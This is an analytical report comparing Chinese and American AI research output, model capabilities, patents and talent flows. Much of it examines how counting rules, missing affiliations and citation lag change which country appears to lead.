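# China and the United States in AI: Research Output, Commercial Use and Subfield Strengths

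## What is compared and what a race would mean

China and the United States build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments, investors and journalists compare the two constantly. They use counts of research papers and patents, scores on tests of AI systems, and estimates of how many people and firms use those systems. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes the best-known collection of such figures every year. According to the latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), China leads in research while the United States leads in notable models. (A notable model is one that the research organisation Epoch AI lists for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for high citation.)

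In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. It called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, giving the United States a clear early lead that some experts put at three years or more (Chow, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek unveiled its R1 model, which Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* describes as a key milestone for the 2017 plan. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which appeared in early tests to rival the best American systems (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model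 stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

### Three questions in one

Being ahead in AI can mean producing the most research, building the most capable systems or using AI the most, and the ranking of countries depends on which is measured. Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index*, a short guide to the Stanford report, that China leads in the number of papers, that an American model led its Chinese rivals by 2.7% in March 2026, and that the United States ranks 24th in the world for the share of its people who use generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images).

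The mismatch has practical causes. Research papers are public, so a company in one country can build on work from another. The companies that build the leading models also produce little of the most influential published research. Stanford HAI found that industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Yet industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Paper counts therefore capture only part of the work done at a company such as OpenAI.

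A country can use AI heavily without building its own models. Lynch names Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as places where use is higher than expected, and neither is a leading builder of notable models.

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) divides the subject in a similar but slightly different way, with one index for the frontier, one for infrastructure and one for diffusion, which is the spread of AI from its developers into ordinary use. Help Net Security's *The next tech divide is written in AI diffusion* explains the groups behind this scheme. Frontier builders create advanced models, infrastructure builders run the data centres and cloud platforms, and users make up the rest. The scheme has an index for data centres but none for research papers. Data centres are a means to the other ends, though, since a country's companies need them both to train models and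 to serve users.

### Models, benchmarks and compute

Most of the systems in these comparisons are language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. After further training, they can answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

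A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models can take the same test. Some benchmarks consist of competition mathematics problems or doctoral-level science questions. Others, such as Terminal-Bench, give practical jobs to AI agents, which are models that carry out actions on a computer as well as answering questions. Models can also be ranked without an answer key. The evaluation company Arena does this by having people compare answers from two models, without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the better one.

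Which model ranks first can depend on the task. Axios reported that in Arena's blind tests, developers preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, meaning the parts of a website that users see. In Arena's broader text ranking, it only tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 had been available for only hours at that point, and Axios cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability in real work.

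Language is one branch of AI, and another is computer vision, which is software that interprets images and video, for instance to recognise a face or find a tumour on a scan. A country can be strong in one branch and weak in another. In 2017 the State Council already counted China as a world leader in visual and voice recognition, but admitted that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, according to DigiChina's translation.

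Compute is the processing power available to train and run models. Analysts usually express the compute behind a training run as a total number of arithmetic operations, and they can often estimate it when the developer has not published it. Epoch AI illustrates two ways of doing so with Llama 2, a model that the American company Meta released in 2023:

- Count the operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ operations.
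- Start from the hardware. Meta used about 1.72 million chip-hours. Multiply that time by the chip's maximum speed, then by 40%, because chips in a large training run work well below their maximum, and the total is about 7.7 × 10²³.

The two results differ by less than a tenth, which is close enough for most purposes. The inputs are harder to get for the newest models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts and training data sizes for several of their largest systems. Stanford HAI concedes that nobody can fully substantiate the apparent American advantage in training compute for recent years. Where neither method works, Epoch AI can infer compute from benchmark scores. This is a reasonable stopgap, but using the resulting figure to explain the scores would be circular.

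Developers also differ in how they release their models. Many keep the model on their own machines and let customers use it over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) listed 27 July 2026 as the release date for the model's weights, and the company released them that day. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, notes that people can now modify the model and run it locally.

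Kimi K3's weights are open, but the model is not open-source in the usual sense, which implies freedom to use the software for any purpose. Its licence requires certain "as a service" businesses with revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using the model commercially (Willison, 2026). Willison also found seven providers offering Kimi K3 through a single marketplace on the day the weights were released. Open weights make it harder to tell who uses AI, since a model from Beijing can run on computers anywhere, for customers unknown to its developer.

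### How a paper or a model gets its country

Counts by country usually classify work as Chinese or American by the institution it comes from. In *Country AI Activity Metrics*, a dataset from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, a paper counts for a country if at least one author lists an organisation there. The Observatory gives the example of a professor who grew up in Chicago. Her papers count for the United States while she works at the University of Texas, but if she moves to the University of Tokyo, her new papers count for Japan.

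Papers are counted by the country of the researcher's institution, regardless of nationality. This matters here because many leading researchers at American institutions come from China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked up 100 top AI researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at US institutions in 2019. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, and ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. Papers the 87 publish from their American posts count toward the American total. The Chinese total covers only papers from institutions in China, so it is a poor measure of Chinese talent.

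Assigning papers to countries by author affiliation is difficult because the data are imperfect. Stanford HAI uses a bibliographic database in which affiliations are sometimes inferred from an author's most recent publications, and many papers have no known country. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that some papers in its *Country Activity Tracker* also lack a country and that others may have the wrong one.

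Sources also differ in how they count papers with authors in several countries. If a paper has two authors in the United States and one in China, Stanford HAI counts it once for each country. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, divides a single credit equally among the authors, according to its *Methodology*, so the United States would get two thirds and China one third.

Epoch AI assigns each model to the country of the organisation that built it, and labels organisations with ties to several countries "Multinational". Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's list but describes a slightly different rule, under which a model belongs to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there. A joint project can therefore count for more than one country.

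Some sources list Hong Kong separately from the rest of China, and this choice can change which country leads. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, Stanford HAI credits 46 to the United States, 41 to China and 15 to Hong Kong. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's briefing based on the same data, includes Hong Kong in China's total, which puts China ahead by 56 to 46.

The combined total of 56 papers, 41 from mainland China and 15 from Hong Kong, may be too high. Stanford HAI counts a paper with authors in both Beijing and Hong Kong once for each place, so adding the two totals counts it twice. The true total is between 41 and 56. China with Hong Kong leads the United States only if at least six of Hong Kong's 15 papers have no author in mainland China. Including Hong Kong hardly changes the count of notable models, since it had one in 2025 and mainland China had 30.

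### What would make it a race

People who call this a race often mean that one side is ahead and also that each side moves faster or takes more risk because of what it believes about the other's position. This pattern is called race dynamics. It is a causal claim about both sides, that Chinese developers or officials do something they would not otherwise have done because of what they think the Americans have, and that the Americans do likewise.

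A difference in scores does not establish that AI developers are racing, in the sense of reacting to each other. Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one, and a year later only three. Moonshot AI may have hurried because of OpenAI. Or it may have hired well, found paying customers at home and read the same papers as everyone else, in which case the gap would have narrowed without either company reacting to the other. Conversely, a company that is comfortably ahead may still cut its safety testing short because it wrongly believes a rival is about to overtake it.

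The harm a race could do also depends on which of the three contests people mean. If universities publish more because a rival country's universities do, the likely result is a number of weak papers. The harm could be much greater if developers of frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given date) skip checks to keep up with a rival country's developers.

Decisions and the reasons people had for them are better evidence, and the 2017 plan contains some. In it, the State Council wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security, and concluded that China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative", in DigiChina's translation. The government thus gave its reading of other countries' plans as a reason to move faster. But it also gave domestic reasons, including an ageing population and the search for new sources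 of growth, and called for minimising the risks of AI while developing it vigorously. Governments may also invoke foreign rivals to win support for policies they want anyway. The plan is therefore moderate evidence that competition led China to move faster, but no evidence that China accepted more risk.

The American response to Kimi K3 is suggestive. Within a week of the launch, Chow reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (The newspaper's owner, Alibaba, had just released one of the models in question.) Chow described Washington as undecided about how tightly to control access to frontier US models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get more of the world to adopt American AI. Either restriction would be a response to China, but neither would by itself make an American company train models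 faster or test them less.

Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the software maker Mozilla, told Axios that American AI companies were "clearly worried". He argued that their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models. That is decent evidence of commercial fear, but evidence of race dynamics would have to show that a company released a model early or dropped a test because of what it thought the other side was about to do.

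## How many AI papers each country publishes

China publishes more AI papers than any other country. According to Stanford HAI, Chinese institutions produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024, against 7.3% for US institutions. A year earlier, Stanford HAI had put China at 23.2%. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses the same database but puts China at 33.1% for 2024. China leads in all of these counts, but the size of its lead, and whether its share is rising or falling, depend on how analysts define an AI paper and how they treat papers with authors in several countries or whose country is unknown.

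### How Stanford counts

Stanford HAI takes its data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. The fullest account of the method is in the appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025):

1. OpenAlex holds more than 260 million publications. Stanford HAI keeps the English-language ones that OpenAlex labels as computer science.
2. A program called the CSO Classifier picks out the papers about AI. It searches each title and abstract for the names of known research topics. It also uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together) to catch topics that the authors describe in other words. Then it removes topics that don't fit with the rest and adds the broader fields above the ones that remain.
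3. Stanford HAI looks up the country of each author's institution and credits the paper once to every country involved, a method called whole counting.

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, 6.3% more than for 2023. That is 41% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex, so the count uses a broad definition of AI.

The first step probably lowers China's count, because it leaves out everything written in Chinese. It also leaves out papers that apply AI in other fields. For example, Stanford HAI acknowledges that it may miss AI research in the social sciences. It is unclear which country's count drops more without these papers.

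Whole counting gives each country a full credit for a joint paper, so countries' percentages of papers would add up to more than 100%. Stanford HAI's shares add up to exactly 100%, including the share with no known country, so they must be percentages of all the credits. Suppose the world published only two papers, one by an American alone and one by an American and a Chinese author together. The United States would get two credits and China one, for shares of 67% and 33%, even though Americans worked on both papers and the Chinese author on half of them. The effect is much smaller with a quarter of a million papers, but China's institutions still appear on somewhat more than 17.8% of the papers in the count.

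### The papers with no country

Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of AI papers from 2024. This happens when the OpenAlex database has no usable affiliation for the authors, for instance because the institution's name is missing or unrecognized. Some of these papers are certainly Chinese and some American, so the published shares are too low for both countries.

One way to correct for this is to take the unknown papers out of the total. In 2024 that leaves 60.75% of the count. China's share becomes 17.76 ÷ 60.75, or 29.2%, and the American share 7.29 ÷ 60.75, or 12.0%. The same sum for 2023 gives almost the same answer:

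| Year | China | United States | No known country | China, leaving out unknowns | United States, leaving out unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23.2% | 9.2% | 20.7% | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 39.3% | 29.2% | 12.0% |

The correction works only if the papers whose country is unknown come from each country in the same proportions as the rest. That is a big assumption, because some publishers and document types supply worse data than others, and researchers in different countries publish in different places. If every unknown paper from 2024 were Chinese, China's share would be 57%, and if every one were American, the United States would lead with 46.5%.

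The United States would lead, though, only if American papers in the unknown group outnumbered Chinese ones by about 27% of the whole group, for example if 37% of it were American and 10% Chinese. Among the papers with a known country, Chinese papers outnumber American ones by 2.4 to 1. China's first place is therefore safe, but the 29% figure could easily be wrong by several points.

The table also explains China's apparent fall of 5.4 points in a single year. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 AI papers are Chinese every year. If the database lacks a country for 20% of all papers in the first year, it identifies 240 of the 300, and China's share comes out at 24%. If it lacks a country for 40% in the second year, it identifies only 180, and the share falls to 18% even though Chinese researchers published just as much.

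Something like this very probably happened in 2024. Europe's share also fell, from 15.2% to 11.1%, and India's from 9.2% to 7.6%. The shares add up to 100%, so another group had to grow, and only the unknown group did. Stanford HAI thinks the jump in unknowns likely reflects changes in OpenAlex's data about papers. It still reports an American decline of 3 percentage points (its two editions imply 1.9), but that decline also disappears when the unknowns are excluded.

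None of this shows that China's share stayed flat. If OpenAlex lost track of Chinese institutions faster than of others, the true share rose.

Press coverage has added to the confusion. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) presents China's shares of publications (23.2%) and citations (20.6%) as findings of the 2026 report. The citation figure is for 2024, but the publication figure is for 2023 and comes from the previous edition, as does the article's patent figure. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence* used the newer publication figure, 17.8%. Someone who read both articles might think that China's output had fallen sharply or that one of the articles was wrong. The top takeaways in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) say that China leads in publication volume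 but don't give a percentage, which may be why The Next Web used an old one.

### Why other counts differ

Hung takes OpenAlex data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs an online AI observatory. Hung counts a paper only if OpenAlex tags it as artificial intelligence or machine learning, which excludes papers on computer vision or language processing that have neither tag. Hung also uses fractional counting, which divides one credit per paper among its authors.

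Most of the gap between Stanford HAI's 17.8% and Hung's 33.1% comes from papers with no known country. Hung's shares add up to 100% across countries, so there is no unknown group to lower them. The two counts use different rules, but their results for China in 2023 are close, at 29.6% in Hung and 29.2% in the corrected Stanford figure.

The two estimates of China's share differ again for 2024, at 33.1% and 29.2%. The gap opened in the year when Stanford HAI's unknown group nearly doubled, as one would expect if a disproportionate number of the newly unknown papers were Chinese. This is weak evidence, because Hung's data also come from OpenAlex and may have gaps of their own, and the two sources define AI differently. Still, it makes a rise in China's share more likely than a fall. Hung's provisional figures for 2025 put China's share at 35.9%, three times the United States' 12.0%.

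Counting rules matter more for that ratio. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, also uses OpenAlex data for 2025 and also leaves out papers with no known country, but finds China on only about twice as many papers as the United States. Poleg uses whole counting. To see what difference this can make, take 90 papers, of which 60 have only Chinese authors, 15 have only American authors and 15 have equal numbers of both:

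- Under whole counting China gets 75 credits and the United States 30, a ratio of 2.5 to 1.
- Under fractional counting China gets 67.5 and the United States 22.5, a ratio of 3 to 1.

Whole counting adds the same amount to China's and the United States' totals for each joint paper, which brings the ratio between them closer to one. It measures how much of the world's AI research a country contributes to, while fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work the country did. Part of the difference between Poleg and Hung must also come from their choice of papers, since Poleg includes only articles whose main topic is AI.

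Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reports that the research technology company Digital Science found about 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, using its own database, Dimensions. That is less than a quarter of Stanford HAI's total. Both databases cover research of all kinds, so Digital Science most likely used a much narrower definition of AI.

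The two sources still give quite similar results for countries, so China's lead evidently doesn't depend on a broad definition of AI. Digital Science found that China's output matched that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined. Stanford HAI's figures give China 17.8% of AI papers, and the United States and Europe together 18.3%.

| Count | Year | Which papers | Credit for joint papers | China to United States |
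|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | English-language computer science papers that a classifier links to AI | One for each country | 2.4 to 1 |
| Hung | 2025 | Papers with an AI or machine learning tag | One, divided among the authors | 3 to 1 |
| Poleg | 2025 | Articles with AI as their main topic | One for each country | About 2 to 1 |

### When China took the lead

In Hung's data, China passed the United States twice. In 2000 the United States had 27.6% of the world's AI papers and China had 4.9%. The two drew level in 2005–06, and by 2010 China had 28.7% and the United States 14.9%. China's share then fell to 17.0% in 2015, and the two countries were nearly level again in 2016 and 2017. After 2020 China pulled ahead again and stayed ahead.

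Stanford HAI puts the turning point in the late 2010s, which fits the second of these crossings. The first is harder to trust, because a country's share of world research doesn't normally fall by two fifths in five years, and a change in which conference proceedings the database covered could cause such a drop. However, Hung notes that a 2024 study by Carchiolo and Malgeri also found China overtaking the United States, using the commercial database Scopus and a list of 18 keywords.

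By Hung's figures, China and the United States were already publishing about the same number of AI papers when China's State Council issued its national AI plan in 2017, so the plan can't explain how China caught up. It may have contributed to the surge after 2020, when China's share rose from 20.6% to 35.9% in five years.

### Who writes the papers

Universities write most AI papers. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of the 2024 total to universities, 12.4% to government institutions, 11.5% to companies and 4.6% to nonprofit organisations, excluding papers whose authors have no known affiliation. Companies write 24.5% of American papers and 18.0% of Chinese ones, and government institutions write 25.1% of Chinese papers.

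These figures need even more care than the national totals. For 2023, Stanford HAI attributed 84.5% of Chinese papers to universities, 8.0% to companies and 7.0% to government institutions. The reported government share more than tripled in the following year, probably because OpenAlex or Stanford HAI began to sort institutions differently.

The 2024 figures also seem inconsistent. Universities wrote 51% to 55% of the papers in each of the United States, China and Europe, so the world figure of 68.1% could be right only if they wrote nearly 90% of the papers everywhere else.

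In both editions, companies write a larger share of American AI research than of Chinese AI research. But China publishes so much more that its companies still publish more papers in total. Multiplying each country's share of publications by the share of its papers that companies write gives Chinese firms a lead of about 1.2 to 1 in 2023 and 1.8 to 1 in 2024.

Companies matter out of proportion to these numbers, because they build nearly all the notable models. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, for example, was among the most-cited AI publications of 2023, but it counts as one paper, like any other. Stanford HAI observes that many company laboratories now publish less often or disclose less when they do.

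Developers also release training code less often. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had no public training code. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it open source for four.

Research that OpenAI keeps private doesn't count toward the American total of published papers. If the researchers used to publish at a university, that total can fall even as American models improve. Hung offers this as one reason for the decline in the American share, citing research that found AI scientists moving from universities to technology companies. The explanation is plausible, particularly because companies write so many American AI papers, but the size of the effect is unknown because there is no count of the papers that companies chose not to write.

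### When AI helps write the papers

Paper counts have become a less useful measure of research output because AI tools have sped up writing a paper, which used to take months. The effect is most visible at arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers, often before other experts have reviewed them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions to arXiv more than doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. According to the news site The Insider, submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026.

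On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each person to two new submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. According to The Insider, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small group of authors who submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time.

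Most of this surge does not yet appear in the national comparisons. Stanford HAI's country shares stop at 2024. About 62,500 of the AI papers it counted that year, nearly a quarter of the total, were in repositories such as arXiv. Editions that cover 2025 and 2026 will include far more repository papers. A jump in either country's output in those years could reflect more research or the same research split across more papers.

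The limit on submissions will do little to prevent this. It applies only to the person who uploads a paper, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns uploading. It is also high relative to national totals. Digital Science counts 30,000 active AI researchers in China, according to Times Higher Education. At the limit of two papers a month each, they could submit 720,000 a year, almost three times the number of AI papers Stanford HAI found worldwide in 2024.

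AI translation and drafting tools might also raise China's share of the papers counted without any increase in its research. Stanford HAI counts only papers in English, and these tools save the most effort for researchers who would rather write in another language. Some Chinese work that would once have appeared only in Chinese may now be published in English and counted.

The number of papers a country publishes is a rough guide to how many people and institutions there do AI research, but it is better to count them directly because one researcher can publish many papers. Digital Science counted 30,000 AI researchers in China, the largest national pool it found. It also found 156 Chinese institutions that each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024, whereas Western research was concentrated in fewer places.

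## Citations, leading papers and patents

Paper counts give every paper equal weight, so citations are the usual way to account for differences in influence. Researchers cite earlier work when they build on it or dispute it, and databases such as OpenAlex count the citations to each paper. A country's citation share is the percentage of all citations to AI papers that go to its papers. Stanford HAI puts the 2024 shares at 20.6% for China, 19.5% for Europe and 12.6% for the United States.

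China's lead over the United States is smaller in citations (1.6 to 1) than in number of papers (2.4 to 1), so the average American paper seems to get about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese paper. This estimate is rough because some of the citations probably go to papers from earlier years, when American institutions wrote a larger share of papers.

Hung finds the reverse. In Hung's data, Chinese papers overtook American ones in citations per paper around 2018–19, and by 2025 they averaged about 38 citations each against about 15. These numbers are hard to believe because papers take time to collect citations, a delay known as citation lag. Hung did the analysis in late 2025 and early 2026, when 2025 papers were at most about a year old, and an average of 38 citations by then would be extraordinary. Lag probably also explains much of the fall Hung reports in American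 impact, from about 70 citations per paper in 2000 to 15 in 2025, since the older papers had 25 more years to collect them. Hung's estimate that China wrote about 48% of high-impact AI papers in 2025, against 13% to 14% for the United States, is questionable for the same reason.

A better method is to compare papers of the same age. In *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, Poleg counts the AI articles that rank in the top 10% for citations among articles from the same year and subfield. The series stops at 2022 so that every article has had three years to collect citations. By that year, Chinese institutions appeared on more of the top 10% articles than American institutions did.

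This is compatible with a higher American average, because a country that publishes twice as many papers can have more highly cited ones even if each of its papers is less likely to be highly cited. Poleg's count is the most careful of the three, and it supports a claim about China's total output of influential papers, not about the typical Chinese paper.

### The most-cited papers

Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year, and there the United States is still ahead:

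| Year of publication | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

These lists cover a tiny share of AI papers. The top 100 for 2024 are about one in every 2,600 published that year. Australia had six papers on the list for 2021, two for 2023 and 14 for 2024, and the sevenfold rise from 2023 to 2024 surely does not reflect an equal improvement in its research.

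As a rough calculation, if each place on the list had a 46% chance of going to a paper with an American author, the American total would typically land about five papers above or below 46. The American lead of five papers in 2024 is therefore no larger than this random variation, and China's gain of eight since 2021 could also be chance. The American fall of 18 is too large to dismiss as chance, so the American decline is better established than the current ranking. The ranking is also uncertain because papers from 2024 are still collecting citations, and the order will change.

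*Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined the most-cited 5% of AI papers, including the preprints in which company laboratories often announce results. In 2010 China produced half as many of these papers as the United States, but by 2019 the two countries were level.

The United States seems to do better on more exclusive lists of papers. It still led narrowly in the top 100 papers for 2024, five years after CSET found parity in the top 5%. The pattern is only suggestive because the two sources use different databases, but it is what one would expect if China caught up first in good research and later in the very best.

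### Citations from home

Researchers tend to cite people from their own country because they meet at seminars, read the same journals and often work on the same problems. CSET found that 65% of the citations to highly cited Chinese papers came from within China. By Hung's count, China was producing about a fifth of the world's AI papers at the time, so only about a fifth of those citations would have come from China if authors everywhere had ignored nationality.

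Citations from within a country inflate the citation counts of any country with a large research community, and China's is the largest. The simplest correction is to count only citations from abroad. CSET found that American papers still led on that measure, and attributes this to the United States having closer ties than China with other leading producers of AI research.

The correction could also erase China's lead in citation share for 2024. If 35% of the citations to all Chinese papers came from abroad, those foreign citations would make up 7.2% of the world total. The United States would then be ahead in foreign citations unless more than about 43% of the citations to its papers came from Americans. The 35% figure describes top papers from several years ago, so the calculation is not enough to establish who leads.

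Ignoring home citations also introduces a bias, because a country with a third of the world's researchers has fewer foreign researchers left to cite it than a small country has. A comparison of just China and the United States would be cleaner if it left out citations from both and counted only those from the rest of the world.

### Papers at leading conferences

AI researchers publish much of their best work at annual conferences, where expert reviewers reject most submissions. NeurIPS, perhaps the most prestigious, accepted about 20% of submissions in 2019. Counting accepted papers avoids home citation. It also avoids citation lag, because reviewers decide before anyone has cited the work.

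The United States led in conference papers until recently. Stanford HAI's *AI Report* (2021) found that China passed the United States in citations to journal papers in 2020, but the United States still had more conference papers and more citations to them. CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 top conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%.

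The change since then has been quick. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that, in samples of NeurIPS authors, the share working at American institutions fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) analysed all accepted papers and found that China had become the largest contributor and was growing faster than any other region. The Economist looked only at lead authors and found that in 2025, for the first time, more papers had a lead author in China than in either America or Europe.

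China's lead at NeurIPS is fairly well established, since two different ways of counting both show it. China may not lead at every conference, because ICML and ICLR, the other two big machine-learning meetings, choose their papers separately, and computer vision has its own conferences. Acceptance shows only that a paper met a conference's standard, so counting accepted papers doesn't distinguish competent work from breakthroughs. Company secrecy also lowers the American count here, as it does for papers in general.

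### Joint papers and shared researchers

CSET found that Chinese and American researchers collaborated on 24% of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019. According to Japanese government analysts, joint research between the two countries across all fields fell by 5% in 2021, but the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found that joint AI research did not fall.

*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) reaches the conclusion in its title. Collaboration may well improve the work, since each side brings skills and equipment the other lacks. But good researchers also find foreign partners more easily, and a joint paper has a home audience in each country to cite it. Both would raise the citations of joint papers even if collaboration did not improve the research.

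The overlap in people is even larger. The Economist's article *China is winning the AI talent race* traced where NeurIPS authors took their first degrees, a common stand-in for where they grew up. In 2025, 51% had taken them in China, up from 29% in 2019, while the American share fell from roughly 20% to 12%. Tsinghua University in Beijing trained 4% of the authors, compared with 1% for MIT, the leading American institution.

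American institutions depend heavily on researchers with a first degree from China, who made up roughly 35% of their 2025 authors. In the 2019 sample that Sheehan and Zhuang used, the share was 27%, close to the 31% who had studied in the United States.

Whether they stay therefore matters to both countries. Sheehan and Zhuang's Carnegie Endowment study, mentioned earlier, used a sample of 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors, of whom 100 had a Chinese first degree and worked at an American institution. Of those 100, 87 stayed in the United States and ten left for China. By 2025, 41 of the 87 worked in companies and 40 were professors.

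With only 100 people in the sample, the true share of such researchers who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Even 79% is high for a period that included visa restrictions, the pandemic and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed.

A few departures can still matter a lot. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance organisation GovAI, warns against inferring a general brain drain from such cases. Qian argues that Chinese laboratories struggle to attract people back because they have less computing power for experiments and pay roughly an eighth as much.

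The bigger change is probably among people who never leave China. The retention study can't detect it because everyone in the sample had already moved to the United States by 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more talented researchers now stay in China from the start. Data in Stanford HAI's report suggest a similar trend among migrants in general. The net inflow of AI researchers and inventors to the United States fell by about 92% from its 2022 peak to 2025, though it was still positive.

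DeepSeek shows what a laboratory can do with researchers trained mostly in their own country. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, studied the researchers behind DeepSeek's five foundational papers and found that nearly all had studied or trained in China (as reported in Fortune, 2026). About a quarter had also studied in the United States, and most of those had returned to China.

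### Patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, for a limited time and only in the country that granted it. Patents come closer to commercial use than papers do, and China's lead in them is enormous. Stanford HAI counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, with 74.2% going to China and 12.1% to the United States. In 2015 the American share was 42.8%. (Stanford HAI's text gives 15,290 American patents for 2024, but its chart gives 15,920, which fits the percentage better.)

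No patent office has an official category for AI, so anyone counting AI patents has to decide which ones qualify. Researchers at the US patent office trained a program to do this, but Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Patents in the United States and China* that only 40.5% of the patents the program labelled as AI were AI patents (its precision), and that it identified only 37.5% of all true AI patents (its recall).

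Fang and colleagues built a replacement in three steps:

1. They took a language model that other researchers had already trained on patent texts, and trained it further on 80% of the patents that the US office had labelled by hand.
2. They tested it on the other 20%. Precision was 97.0% and recall 91.3%.
3. They ran it on US and Chinese patents, using English abstracts and claims for the Chinese ones. As a check, they confirmed that the Chinese patents it labelled as AI cited American AI patents more heavily, and used more similar vocabulary, than other Chinese patents did.

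The new program is clearly better, but the test probably overstates how well it works, because the hand-labelled examples were meant to be clear cases and the full record contains many borderline ones. There was also no hand-labelled set of Chinese patents to test it on.

By this count, China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States 48,197, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), leads with these numbers. They come from a very broad definition, under which about a fifth of all patents in each country involve AI. Stanford HAI found fewer AI patents worldwide in 2024 than Fang and colleagues found in China alone in 2023.

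China's lead in AI patents is about the same as its lead in patents generally. In the study's data, China granted 895,488 patents of all kinds in 2023 and the United States granted 227,499, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. In 2014, AI made up 3% of Chinese patents and 15% of American ones. China's share has since caught up with the American share but not passed it.

Fang and colleagues also count patents by the office that granted them, regardless of who owns them, and many of the 48,197 granted in America belong to foreign owners. The ten largest holders of American AI patents include Canon, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba from Japan and Samsung from South Korea, alongside IBM, Microsoft and Google.

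The ten largest holders of AI patents in China are all Chinese. Five are universities, and the others are Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and the state-owned electricity company State Grid. Ostertag (2026), in *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier*, reports that universities filed 27% of patents in China and 3.3% in the United States in the technologies that the US Department of Defense considers critical, which go well beyond AI.

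### What the patents are worth

American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. Stanford HAI compares the 51.9% with the American share of AI patents, 12.1%, as a sign of influence, but the comparison is unfair to China because the citations cover 15 years of patents and the 12.1% covers only 2024. By Fang and colleagues' count, the two countries granted almost the same number of AI patents between 2010 and 2023, about 650,000 each, and the American ones were older on average and had more time to collect citations.

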